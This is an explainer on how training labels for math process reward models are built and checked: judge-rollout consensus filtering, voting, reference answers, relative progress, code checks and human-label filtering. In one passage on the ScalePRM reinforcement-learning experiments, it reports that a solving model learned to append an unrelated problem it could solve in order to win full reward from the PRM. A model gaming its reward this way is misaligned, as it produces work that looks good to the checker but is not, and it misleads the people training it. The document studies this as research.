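| Solution | Successful rollouts (of 8) after each step | Rollout label | Judge label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 5, 0, 0 | Step 3 | Step 3 | Kept, targets (1, 1, 0) |
| B | 6, 8, 8, 8 | No error | No error | Kept, targets (1, 1, 1, 1) |
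| C | 2, 0, 1, 8 | Step 2 | No error | Discarded |
| D | 8, 3, 7, 8 | No error | Step 2 | Discarded |
| E | 6, 5, 1, 0 | Step 4 | Step 3 | Discarded |

Solution C ends in the right answer, so its step 2 may well be correct, and the eight failures may only show that the problem is hard. In D, either the judge wrongly flagged step 2, or step 2 is wrong and some rollouts recovered from it. E is modelled on the cosine solution, where a repair moves the rollout label from step 3 to step 4. The judge is right about E, but the filter can't detect this, so it discards the solution.

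The published description leaves several details open. Zhang and colleagues keep a solution when both sources agree on the location of the error, which suggests that locations one step apart count as a disagreement, though they don't say so. They also don't mention solutions in which neither source finds an error, but the filter must keep these, or the PRM would never train on a complete, correct solution. They don't say what happens to judge outputs that a program can't read. The most important omissions are the share of kept solutions that carry an error label and the share of kept labels that are right. Running both labellers on ProcessBench and applying the filter would give an estimate of the second share.

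### What filtering did to the trained models

The filter kept about 350,000 of the 860,000 solutions that the team had used to compare judge and rollout labels, or 41%. It therefore removed about 59% of the data, not 40% as Duan and colleagues say. In a larger run, it reduced 3 million samples to 1.5 million. The table gives the scores of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on the data before and after filtering.

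| Training data | Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860,000 | Rollouts, hard | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| 860,000 | Judge | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| 350,000 kept from these | Judge and rollouts agree | 46.3 | 65.7 |
| 3 million | Rollouts, soft | 40.2 | 65.4 |
| 3 million | Rollouts, hard | 40.2 | 65.4 |
| 1.5 million kept from these | Agreed, soft | 49.3 | 65.4 |
| 1.5 million kept from these | Agreed, hard | 66.5 | 67.2 |

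In the smaller run, filtering beat rollout labels by about six points on ProcessBench and roughly matched judge labels with 41% of the data. Zhang and colleagues present this as a gain in data efficiency. That may be true, but the obvious control, a PRM trained on a random 350,000 of the judge-labelled solutions, is missing. The table shows that more data doesn't always help with rollout labels. If performance with judge labels levels off in the same way, a random subset might have done as well as the filtered one.

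The larger run shows a much bigger gain, 26 points for hard labels, but it has no PRM trained on judge labels alone. In the smaller run such a PRM did as well as the filtered one, so most of the 26 points could come from the judge, with the rollouts adding little. Together, the two runs show that filtering greatly improves on rollout labels, but not that it improves on judge labels.

It is also unclear why filtering led to 46.3 in one run and 66.5 in the other. The larger filtered set has about four times as many samples and includes solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models, while only the older Qwen2-Math-Instruct models wrote the solutions in the smaller set. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models wrote 768 of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, or 23%, and the older ones wrote none, so the larger set is more like the test data. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, since training on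 the same solutions with unfiltered rollout labels gave only 40.2. Perhaps more varied data helps only once the labels are clean enough.

### Why hard labels gained more

Under the any-success rule, soft and hard labels can differ only at steps with at least one successful rollout. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the hard target is 1 and the soft target is 0.25. If none succeed, both targets are 0.

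Before filtering, a step with only one successful rollout is ambiguous. In the earlier example with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, such a step was correct 55% of the time. A hard target of 1 is therefore wrong almost as often as it is right, and a soft target of 0.125 is no better. Zhang and colleagues similarly suspect that noise hid the difference between hard and soft targets.

Filtering adds the judge's verdict to the rollout evidence. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct steps and half of wrong ones. If it accepts a step with one success, the chance that the step is correct rises from 55% to 70%, which makes the hard target clearly better. The judge's verdict doesn't change the soft target, which is still 0.125 because it measures how often the completion model succeeds.

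A PRM trained with squared error learns to predict the average target, so on a hard problem it may learn to score correct steps at about 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would then report errors in flawless solutions, however well the filter had worked. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that targets below 1 for fully correct steps make it harder for the PRM to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

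Some of the 17-point gap between hard and soft labels could come from the cut-off. A PRM trained on soft labels might do better with a lower cut-off, but the team doesn't report results for other values. The 1.8-point gain in best-of-8 from hard labels is less certain than the gain in F1, because the 65.4 for soft labels before filtering comes from a chart, while a table for what seems to be the same PRM gives 64.4.

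### When agreement makes a label more accurate

A little arithmetic shows when the filter should help. Let a be the probability that the judge's label is right, b the probability that the rollout label is also right in that case, and m the probability that the rollout label matches the judge's when the judge is wrong. The share of kept labels that are right is

$$\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)\,m}$$

This is higher than a, the judge's own accuracy, exactly when b is larger than m. So the rollouts only need to agree with the judge more often when it is right than when it is wrong, even if they aren't accurate themselves.

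A flawed solution with six steps has seven possible labels, one of which is right. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge is right 50% of the time and the rollouts 30%, independently of each other, and that the errors of both are spread evenly over the six wrong labels. Both are then right 15% of the time, and they give the same wrong label 6 × (0.5/6) × (0.7/6) = 5.8% of the time. The filter keeps about 21% of such solutions, and 72% of the kept labels are right. The kept labels are more accurate than those of either source because two right labels always match, while two wrong labels usually differ.

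The result changes if both sources favour the same wrong label. Let the judge be right 50% of the time as before, but say "no error" 40% of the time and pick another step 10% of the time. Let the rollouts be right 30% of the time, give "no error" 50% of the time and another step 20% of the time. Then:

- both are right in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of cases;
- both give "no error" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%;
- both pick the same wrong step in 0.1 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.4%.

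The filter now keeps about 35% of the solutions, but only 42% of the kept labels are right, compared with 50% for the judge alone. In the formula, b is 0.30 and m is 0.41.

### Solutions that end in the right answer

The judge and the rollouts can agree on a false "no error" only if rollouts succeed from every step, including the last. In a solution with a wrong final answer, the last step usually states that answer, so rollouts from there have nothing left to do and nearly always fail. When they fail, the rollout label marks an error somewhere in the solution. If the judge misses the error and returns "no error", the labels differ and the filter discards the solution.

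False agreement on "no error" therefore occurs mostly in flawed solutions with correct answers. It should be very common there, because the rollouts nearly always pass the incorrect step and a lenient judge often does too. The next table applies the same arithmetic to 1,000 invented solutions. Each set of rates lists, in order, the chances of the right label, a false "no error", and a label on the wrong step. The rates are guesses, chosen to reflect the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

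| Solutions | Judge | Rollouts | Kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 flawed, wrong answer | 50% / 40% / 10% | 30% / 0% / 70% | 66 | 91% |
| 100 flawed, right answer | 35% / 55% / 10% | 5% / 90% / 5% | 51 | 3% |
| 500 flawless | 90% / – / 10% | 60% / – / 40% | 273 | 99% |

The filter keeps 390 of the 1,000 solutions, and 85% of their labels are right, compared with 68.5% of the judge's labels on the full set. The improvement comes from discarding all 160 errors that the judge missed in solutions with wrong answers. But half of the flawed solutions with right answers stay in the training data, nearly always with the label "no error".

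In this example, the final-answer check described earlier would give most of the improvement without rollouts. Rejecting a judge's "no error" when the final answer is wrong would leave 840 solutions with 82% of their labels right. Zhang and colleagues don't test this check by itself, so it is an open question whether rollouts add much beyond it on real data.

The calculation also assumes that the two sources err independently within each kind of solution. In the Qwen pipeline, the judge and the completion models belong to the same family, so they may make the same mathematical mistakes. If a completion model and the judge had both learned the false cosine identity, the completion model would continue from it without correcting it, and the judge would accept it.

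Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured such shared errors in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using panels of judges that picked the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. For three frontier models from different companies, the correlation was 0.56, even though they were right more than 90% of the time on the same dataset. These three made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

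These were preference judgments, so the numbers don't carry over to step labels. But the finding gives a reason to pair a judge with something other than a second judge. Rollout labels come from solving the problem and comparing the result with a known answer, so at least some of their errors should have different causes from a judge's. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) provides similar, tentative evidence from selecting training solutions by their final answers. Fine-tuning a model on solutions whose answers matched the consensus of other models raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points when the majority answer among the model's own solutions was used instead. Each figure comes from a single training run, and on GSM8K the consensus of other models lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

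### What the released models do with such solutions

The released PRMs are much better than the other PRMs in the comparison at finding errors in solutions that reach the right answer, although by this reasoning they should be poor at it. Zhang and colleagues report that, on the 521 flawed solutions with correct answers in ProcessBench, the released 7-billion-parameter model locates the error in 53.9% of cases and the 72-billion-parameter model in 58.1%. The figure is 38.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K, 26.2% for the one trained on the judge's labels for the 860,000 solutions, and 22.2% for the one trained on rollout labels.

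These are plain averages over the four problem sets, and GSM8K contributes only seven cases, so one case there moves the average by 3.6 points. If every case counts equally, the rates are about 56% for the 7B model, 66% for the 72B model and 33% for the PRM800K model, which gives the larger Qwen model a clearer lead than in the published averages.

The table below compares these cases with flawed solutions in general. In each cell, the first number is the share of all flawed solutions in which the PRM found the error, and the second is the same share for flawed solutions with correct answers.

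| PRM | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0 / 68.1 | 55.7 / 48.4 | 55.2 / 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.2 / 76.6 | 67.9 / 62.7 | 64.8 / 64.5 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 48.0 / 50.0 | 35.7 / 31.7 | 29.8 / 28.2 |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd | 18.9 / 9.6 | 7.4 / 4.3 | 4.0 / 1.2 |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels is much worse at finding errors in solutions that reach the correct answer, as one would expect from labels that mark such errors as correct steps. The original Math-Shepherd model shows a smaller drop on MATH and none on Omni-MATH. The released Qwen models find errors about as often whether or not the final answer is correct, except on OlympiadBench, where they do worse when it is correct.

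One likely reason is that a PRM scores each step without access to the steps after it, so its score for step 3 can't depend on whether the solution ends in 152 or 28. A false identity looks the same in both cases, so a PRM trained to reject it in solutions with wrong answers will also reject it in solutions with right ones. A label of 1 on the same kind of step elsewhere in the data raises the score, but it doesn't give the PRM a separate rule for solutions that reach the right answer.

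Such labels may also be rare in the training data. Using human checks, Zhang and colleagues found wrong steps in 5.1% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's correct-answer solutions for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH. If most of the training problems are closer in difficulty to MATH than to Omni-MATH, mislabelled solutions of this kind would be a small minority. The team doesn't describe the difficulty of its problems, so this is a guess.

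The judge may also catch more of these errors than its reputation suggests. The ProcessBench results for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct don't separate flawed solutions with correct final answers from those with wrong ones. Each time the judge reports one of these errors and the rollouts miss it, filtering removes a bad label from the training set. Larger and more varied data probably helped too. None of these explanations has been tested. A simple test would be to train a PRM on the filtered data without the correct-answer solutions to hard problems, and see whether its detection rate for these errors changes.

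### The released models

For the released models, Zhang and colleagues followed the rollout procedure described earlier, with about 500,000 problems, six to eight solutions per problem and eight rollouts per step. They generated the solutions with Qwen2-Math-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models with 7 or 72 billion parameters. They then added judge labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, applied the consensus filter, and trained the PRMs on hard labels, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct with each model's output layer replaced by two new linear layers.

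They don't state how much data remained after filtering for these two models. The table below compares the models' results on ProcessBench with the judge's. Zheng and colleagues tested the judge with a single output and with a vote over eight. Each cell gives the share of flawed solutions in which the model or judge identified the right step, and the share of flawless solutions it accepted as correct.

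| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.0 / 96.4 | 68.0 / 90.4 | 55.7 / 85.5 | 55.2 / 83.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.7 / 97.9 | 74.2 / 88.2 | 67.9 / 82.0 | 64.8 / 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Judge, eight votes | 62.8 / 96.9 | 46.3 / 93.1 | 38.7 / 92.6 | 36.6 / 90.9 | 61.2 |
| Judge, one output | 61.4 / 98.4 | 45.3 / 91.9 | 33.7 / 88.5 | 33.7 / 88.4 | 58.5 |

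The 7B model outscored every open model the team tested as a judge, including QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 71.5. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, well ahead of both PRMs.

The PRMs' advantage is much smaller when they pick solutions. On best-of-8 with solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the 7B PRM scored 67.6 and the 72B PRM 69.3. A majority vote scored 66.2, and the 7B PRM beat it on all seven benchmarks. But Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model from the same team, scored 68.9 without step labels. With solutions from the 72B solver, the 7B PRM scored slightly below the majority vote, 69.9 to 70.2, and the 72B PRM tied with the outcome model.

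Larger samples didn't change this much. With 64 solutions per problem on a partly different set of benchmarks, the 7B PRM scored 56.1 against 56.3 for the vote, and the 72B PRM scored 59.2 against 60.5 for the outcome model. The team also used its PRMs to guide Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which proposed eight versions of each next step and continued from the one with the highest score. This gave 66.6 with the 72B PRM, compared with 66.5 when the outcome model chose among eight finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that always taking the highest-scoring step may be the problem, since a correct step can still fail to lead to a solution.

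### How the 7B model passed its judge

The 7B PRM scores 73.5, which is surprising because the 72B judge that helped label its data scores 61.2. Weighted by the number of solutions, the PRM finds 60% of the errors in ProcessBench, compared with 42% for the judge. The PRM is also less lenient, passing 88% of flawless solutions while the judge passes 93%. A PRM trained on the judge's labels alone was even more lenient than the judge.

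The comparison is inexact because the judge's benchmark score comes from a different prompt and a vote over eight outputs. If the labelling used one output per solution, 58.5 is the better score to compare against, and the gap grows from 12 to 15 points. The labelling prompt may also have worked better than the benchmark prompt, which would make the true gap smaller. Nobody has published a ProcessBench score for the judge with the labelling prompt.

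A PRM can outperform its labeller because it learns from many similar steps at once. Suppose the judge catches a certain kind of false identity 60% of the time, depending on chance details of its critique. A PRM trained on these labels should give such steps a score of about 0.4, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so it rejects them every time. The cut-off works like a majority vote over the training set. But if the judge catches the error only 40% of the time, the score is about 0.6, and the PRM never rejects it. This may help explain why the PRM trained on judge labels was so lenient on hard problems, where the judge misses more than half of the errors. It doesn't explain the result on GSM8K, where the judge finds most of them.

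The filter can push such a step back below the cut-off. Suppose the judge catches the error 40% of the time and the rollouts catch it 70% of the time, independently. Both reject the step in 28% of cases and both accept it in 18%. Among the solutions the filter keeps, 61% reject the step, so the PRM's score drops from 0.6 to about 0.39 and it now flags the error. If the rollouts catch the error only 30% of the time, the score rises to 0.78 instead. (This treats the step in isolation and ignores the possibility of agreement on another step.)

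Rollouts also add the known answers, which the judge never had. Every solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, and the filter drops those that the judge marks as correct. This should make the PRM stricter than its judge, and the released models are stricter.

Finally, the PRM starts from a model specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored only 19.9 on ProcessBench as a prompted judge, but a model may be able to recognise an error without being good at following instructions to report it. Fine-tuning the same model on PRM800K raised the score to 56.5, so the model probably already contained much of the necessary knowledge.

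The published experiments explain only part of the released model's score of 73.5. The same base model scored 40.2 when trained on 3 million samples with hard rollout labels, and filtering raised this to 66.5, five points above the judge. No experiment explains the remaining seven points, though more data or different training settings are the obvious candidates. Gan and colleagues measured 70.5 for the released model, so some of that gap may come from differences in how teams run the test.

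### What the filter throws away

Discarding half or more of the data may be harmful because the discarded solutions can't be a random sample. Suppose a judge passes 90% of flawless six-step solutions. In the earlier example, where each rollout had a 20% chance of success, only about 40% of such solutions escaped a false first-error label, so the filter would keep about 36%. If the chance is 60%, as it might be on an easier problem, the filter keeps about 90%, which is two and a half times as many.

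Flawed solutions to hard problems have a similar disadvantage because they tend to be longer, which gives the judge and the rollouts more steps to disagree about. In ProcessBench, flawed solutions average 5.3 steps for GSM8K and 8.6 for Omni-MATH. Experts also find it harder to agree on them. Zheng and colleagues report that the first three annotators gave the same label to 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. The filter is likely to remove a solution if competent readers would disagree about where the error is.

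The filter also removes solutions whose errors a good solver can repair, such as solution E. A judge's reading is often most valuable on these solutions, because rollouts can't supply the label.

The filter also changes the proportion of solutions labeled with an error. In the example with 1,000 solutions, the judge marks an error in about a third, but only 18% of the kept solutions have an error label. This is another reason to want the real figure, since a PRM trained on few errors could become too likely to pass incorrect steps.

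The released models show no obvious damage from any of this. Their lead over the judge is larger on the two Olympiad-level sets than on GSM8K. However, ProcessBench might not reveal such damage, because it also discarded solutions on which its experts couldn't agree. Both the training set and the test therefore leave out many contested solutions, and a PRM could judge them poorly without losing points.

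## Later ways of cross-checking judge labels

Consensus filtering checks the judge against rollouts. It needs known answers and a lot of compute, and it discards half or more of the solutions. Later methods check the judge against other sources, such as more verdicts from the same judge, reference answers, stricter rollout labels or human labels. A check is most useful when its mistakes differ from the judge's.

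### More verdicts from the same judge

The simplest check is to run the judge again. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, then had Qwen3-32B judge each solution 16 times without seeing the known answer. Each verification explains and judges every step, and a step's label is the majority verdict across the 16 verifications. For each solution, the team then randomly picked one verification that matched the majority on every step and used it for training. About 63,000 of the 64,000 solutions remained after this procedure, so it discards far less data than consensus filtering.

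The PRMs in this study are generative, meaning they write their verdicts as text instead of returning a score from a new output layer. One version writes only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, and the other explains each verdict first. The table gives the ProcessBench F1 of both versions for six labeling methods.

| Source of the labels | PRM writes verdicts only | PRM explains its verdicts |
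|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One verification, which the judge then criticises and revises | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on whether the solution is right | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same vote, followed by a revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Verification with the known answer in the prompt | 66.4 | 63.2 |

The judge, the problems and the base model are the same in every row, so the differences come from the checking. Voting on each step added 3.6 points for one version of the PRM and 5.9 for the other. Voting only on the verdict for the whole solution produced most of that gain.

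Members of the team also labelled 788 steps in 75 solutions by hand, without seeing the judge's labels. Single verifications matched the human labels on 76% of steps, and majority verdicts matched them on 89%. Voting removed more than half of the disagreements, which suggests that many of this judge's mistakes were random. However, the sample is small, and the people who labelled it also designed the method.

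Extra verdicts can partly make up for a weaker judge. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge, voting on each step raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1, compared with 63.9 for single verifications by the 32-billion-parameter judge.

### When a vote repeats the mistake

A vote helps only on steps where the judge is right more often than not. Suppose the judge rejects a particular wrong step with probability q each time it runs, independently of the other runs. With 15 runs, which rules out ties, the majority rejects the step with probability

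$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}q^k(1-q)^{15-k}$$

| Chance that one run rejects the wrong step | Chance that the majority rejects it |
|---|---|
| 70% | 95% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 30% | 5% |

When the judge flags a wrong step in 70% of runs, the vote corrects nearly all the runs that miss it. When the judge flags the step in only 30% of runs, the vote usually overrules the runs that catch it. If 70% of the errors in a dataset are the kind the judge usually catches and 30% are the kind it usually misses, single runs catch 58% of all errors and the vote catches 68%. If the two kinds are equally common, both methods catch 50%.

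Training a PRM on single verdicts already averages out some of the judge's errors, but the gains Rahman and colleagues measured suggest that 63,000 examples aren't enough to remove them all.

In their reinforcement learning experiments, majority voting ended up rewarding a shared mistake. They sampled 16 solutions per problem and rewarded those whose final answer matched the most common one. At first this worked about as well as rewarding the known answer. After 150 training steps, performance collapsed because the model had learned to write the same wrong answer every time. A judge that labels a fixed set of solutions isn't trained to agree with itself, so its votes shouldn't collapse this way, but voting still can't catch an error that most runs miss.

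Using the PRM as the reward worked better. The version that explains its verdicts raised the solving model's average on six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for rewarding known answers. The version that writes only verdicts reached 44.1%, although it has the higher ProcessBench score. The team first had to restrict the format of the solutions, because otherwise the solving model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM gave it full marks for that.

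Voting step by step can also change a label. In the earlier example of eight outputs, three report no error, three put the first error at step 3 and two put it at step 4. If an output that rejects step 3 also rejects everything after it, step 3 gets three rejections and step 4 gets five, so the first-error label is step 4. If outputs assess later steps on their own merits, neither step gets a majority and the label is "no error", even though five of the eight outputs reported an error.

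### Different prompts for the same judge

Changing the prompt might produce more varied mistakes than running one prompt repeatedly. In *AURORA*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) used three prompts with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same judge as in the Qwen team's pipeline. The prompts differ mainly in whether they include a worked example and whether they repeat the instructions to make the model read them again.

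For each prompt, the pipeline samples several outputs and takes the majority verdict on each step. It then averages the results over the prompts. With H prompts, G outputs per prompt and verdicts v of 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong), the target for step i is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\operatorname{mode}\big(v_{i,h,1},\dots,v_{i,h,G}\big)$$

If the judge rejects step 3 of the cosine solution under two of the three prompts, the step's target is 0.33. A soft label from rollouts depends on whether a model can finish the solution, but this target depends only on the judge's verdicts, so a correct step on a hard problem gets 1 if the judge accepts it under every prompt.

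Tan and colleagues compared the resulting labels with human labels on UniversalBench, a benchmark they built. The prompts performed about equally well overall but had different strengths. A majority vote across them improved the labels only a little, while averaging helped more. The small gain from voting may mean that the judge makes mostly the same mistakes under every prompt, since one model answers all of them. Under some of the prompts, the judge also gives only a list of verdicts, without the written checking that judges seem to need.

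### Reference answers

AURORA also gives the reference answer to the judge and, with probability 0.5 during training, to the PRM, along with the problem and the steps so far. Tan and colleagues call this reverse verification. The PRM learns to use the answer when it is available and to evaluate steps without it otherwise. In the cosine problem, the answer 152 is extra evidence against step 3, because the cosine of 152° is negative and step 3 sets cos 208° equal to a positive number.

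The training set has 690,000 samples, drawn from solutions that five models wrote to competition and school problems. The judge marks every step and is told to reject any step that depends on an earlier error. The labels therefore continue past the first error, unlike those in most of the work described so far.

The resulting model, Universal-PRM-7B, scores 74.3 on ProcessBench. Qwen's released PRM, which has the same base model, scores 73.5. The lead comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where the scores are 85.8 and 82.4. On each of the other three sets, the two differ by 0.1 points. Tan and colleagues found that the PRM did better with the reference answer than without it, but they don't say which condition produced the 74.3.

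The lead is larger on UniversalBench, at 74.5 to 65.6. This benchmark scores every step of a solution, including those after the first error, and many of its solutions come from models that reason at length. The comparison favours Universal-PRM-7B because it was trained on labels for every step, whereas Qwen's PRM was never trained on steps after the first error.

*ScalePRM* tests more cleanly what the reference answer adds to a judge. Giving the judge the answer raised F1 over single verifications without it, by 2.5 points for the PRM that writes only verdicts and by 3.4 for the one that explains them. Voting on each step raised F1 by more and required no known answers. Rahman and colleagues attribute the smaller gain from the reference answer to anchoring, in which the judge accepts flawed steps because the solution's final answer is right and rejects sound ones because it is wrong.

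A judge may anchor on the reference answer, and the weaker judge that Wu and colleagues tested with reference answers showed signs of this. But in *ScalePRM* the answer helped on balance, despite any anchoring. The judge appears to have run once with the answer and 16 times without it, which would make the comparison uneven. Running it 16 times with the answer might work better than either.

A PRM that relies on a reference answer is of limited use for choosing among solutions to a new problem, because if the answer were known, a program could compare each solution's final answer with it. Such a PRM is mainly useful in training, where answers are available and the aim is to reject solutions that reach them through wrong steps.

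### Relative progress

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, kept agreement between judge and rollout labels. They replaced the any-success rule for rollout labels with relative progress, which compares the success rate after a step with the rate before it.

Let m_t be the share of rollouts that reach the known answer after step t, and m_0 the share of attempts that do so from the start. The relative progress of step t is

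$$P_t=\frac{m_t}{m_{t-1}}$$

and the step counts as correct if P_t is at least 0.8. Once the success rate drops to zero, all later steps count as wrong.

The rule changes the outcome for three of the five invented solutions in the earlier consensus filtering example. The table assumes that step 1 passes in each of them.

| Solution | Successful rollouts (of 8) | Any-success label | Relative progress label | Judge label | Result with relative progress |
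|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 5, 0, 0 | Step 3 | Step 2 (5/7 = 0.71) | Step 3 | Discarded, previously kept |
| B | 6, 8, 8, 8 | No error | No error | No error | Kept |
| C | 2, 0, 1, 8 | Step 2 | Step 2 | No error | Discarded |
| D | 8, 3, 7, 8 | No error | Step 2 (3/8 = 0.38) | Step 2 | Kept, previously discarded |
| E | 6, 5, 1, 0 | Step 4 | Step 3 (1/5 = 0.20) | Step 3 | Kept, previously discarded |

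Solution E shows the advantage. The one successful rollout after step 3 is no longer enough for that step to count as correct, because the success rate fell from five in eight to one in eight.

In Solution A, step 2 fails because successes drop from seven to five, which may be chance. If a step leaves a true success rate of 70% unchanged, the measured ratio still falls below 0.8 about 21% of the time with eight rollouts and about 3% of the time with 64. Zhao and colleagues use 64 rollouts for most problems, 128 for those that the model solves less than 10% of the time and 32 for those that it solves at least 90% of the time. Using more rollouts helps less on hard problems. If the true success rate is 20%, a step that leaves it unchanged still fails roughly a quarter of the time with 64 rollouts.

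Labeling steps by relative progress can also reject a true statement that leads the completion model in an unhelpful direction. Zhao and colleagues accept this because they want a positive step to be both correct and beneficial. A judge that looks only for errors would pass such a step, so the two labels would disagree and the agreement filter would discard the solution.

### Code as a second check

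The judge in this pipeline is QwQ-32B. For each step, it writes an analysis and a short Python program that tests the step. The pipeline runs the program and adds the output to the text, and QwQ-32B continues from there. If the output contradicts the analysis, the model usually reconsiders until the two agree. For step 3 of the cosine solution, a program that prints cos 208° and cos(−28°) would return about −0.88 and +0.88, showing that they are not equal.

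Code fails differently from a language model because an interpreter doesn't make arithmetic errors, but the judge still has to choose what to compute. A program that recomputes 208 − 180 = 28 would run without errors but wouldn't test the false identity.

The solutions come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which attempted the 7,500 training problems of MATH up to 2,048 times each. The filter keeps a solution only if the judge and relative progress agree on all its labels. It discards about 51% of the data and leaves 23,000 items. The conference version of *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these items examples, and they can't all be separate problems because there are only 7,500.

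GenPRM-7B, a reasoning model fine-tuned on this data, scores 75.2 on ProcessBench with one verification per step and 80.5 when it averages eight. The table compares different rules for turning rollouts into labels.

| Rule for a correct step | F1, one verification | F1, eight verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Any rollout succeeds | 73.2 | 78.5 |
| Relative progress of at least 0.1 | 73.5 | 78.7 |
| At least 0.5 | 73.5 | 78.9 |
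| At least 0.8 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| At least 1.0 | 72.3 | 79.0 |

Relative progress with a threshold of 0.8 scored 2.0 points higher than the any-success rule in both columns. The gain is modest, and the thresholds were compared on ProcessBench itself, so part of it may be luck. On OlympiadBench, the any-success rule scored higher by 1.0 point with one verification and 2.2 points with eight. With one verification, requiring that a step never lower the success rate did worse than the any-success rule, probably because the measured rate often drops a little by chance.

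Most of GenPRM's gain over a PRM that answers only yes or no comes from the written analysis. The yes-or-no PRM, trained on the same 23,000 examples, scores 60.0, 15.2 points below GenPRM-7B with one verification. With eight verifications, a PRM trained on analyses without code scores 78.8, and adding code raises that by 1.7 points. These comparisons measure how much analysis and code help the trained PRM at test time, but not how many of the judge's labels the code corrected. The main experiments also don't include a PRM trained on unfiltered data, so they don't isolate the agreement filter's effect.

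### Human labels as a check on written critiques

Where human labels already exist, they can check a judge more directly than rollouts can. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used PRM800K labels this way in *Process Reward Models That Think* to train ThinkPRM, another generative PRM. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write critiques of PRM800K solutions and kept a critique only if it gave a readable verdict on every step, all the verdicts matched the human labels, and it was not too long. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which cover about 8,000 human step labels.

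Human labels are the standard for correctness, and the judge writes the reasoning. Gao and colleagues prompted their critic with the correct labels, but ThinkPRM's judge has to reach its verdicts without seeing them, so a critique that matches the labels is more likely to contain a real check. Its reasoning may still be wrong even when its verdicts are right, as Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a critique that accepts every step without checking anything will always match the labels on a flawless solution.

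They filtered partly because they saw judges produce unusable outputs, which the ProcessBench results had only suggested. Changing a few words of the instruction could move a judge's F1 by 3 to 4 points. Some judges tried to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. For a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, accurate critiques were mostly under 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while inaccurate ones often ran to 7,000 or 8,000. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 critiques, F1 rose for every model tested, and the smallest gained more than 70 points. Much of that gain probably came from producing usable verdicts more often.

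The experiment that best isolates the check compares two filters. One keeps a critique only if all its step verdicts match the human labels. The other uses only the final answer, and keeps a critique if it accepts the last step when the answer is right or rejects that step when the answer is wrong.

The final-answer filter is weaker and lets through many bad critiques. For example, a critique of the cosine solution could mark the false identity in step 3 as correct and step 4 as the first error. It would still pass if it also marked the last step as wrong, because the final answer, 28, is wrong. Filtering with the human labels would remove it. The final-answer filter also passes a critique that marks every step as correct in a flawed solution with a correct answer.

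Filtering by human labels left 65,000 critiques, and filtering by final answers left 128,000. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used the resulting PRMs to guide a search on MATH problems. The PRM trained on the smaller, human-filtered set was clearly better. So wrong verdicts in the middle of a critique make the PRM worse even when the verdict at the end is right, and doubling the data doesn't make up for it.

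This is good evidence for checking every step, but it has limits. The search used 100 problems and measured the share of correct final answers, not how well the PRM locates errors. The better filter also used tens of thousands of human-labelled solutions. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using rollout labels where there are no human ones, but that would amount to consensus filtering of critiques, with the weaknesses of rollouts.

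Trained on the 1,000 critiques, ThinkPRM outperformed conventional PRMs trained on up to 712,000 human step labels by as much as 8 points on ProcessBench. But ThinkPRM starts from a reasoning model and writes at length before each verdict, so this result is better evidence about generative PRMs than about the filter.

### Consistency across a batch

uPRM, a method by Gadetsky and colleagues, checks each label against the labels of other solutions in the same batch, without using answers, human labels or written critiques. Because the check uses no outside information, it cannot directly detect when the labels are wrong.

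The starting point is a score for a single solution. A program inserts a plus sign after each step up to a candidate first error and a minus sign after that step. A language model, here Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads the marked solution and assigns a probability to each sign. If p_t^+ and p_t^− are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t, the score for an error at step j is

$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

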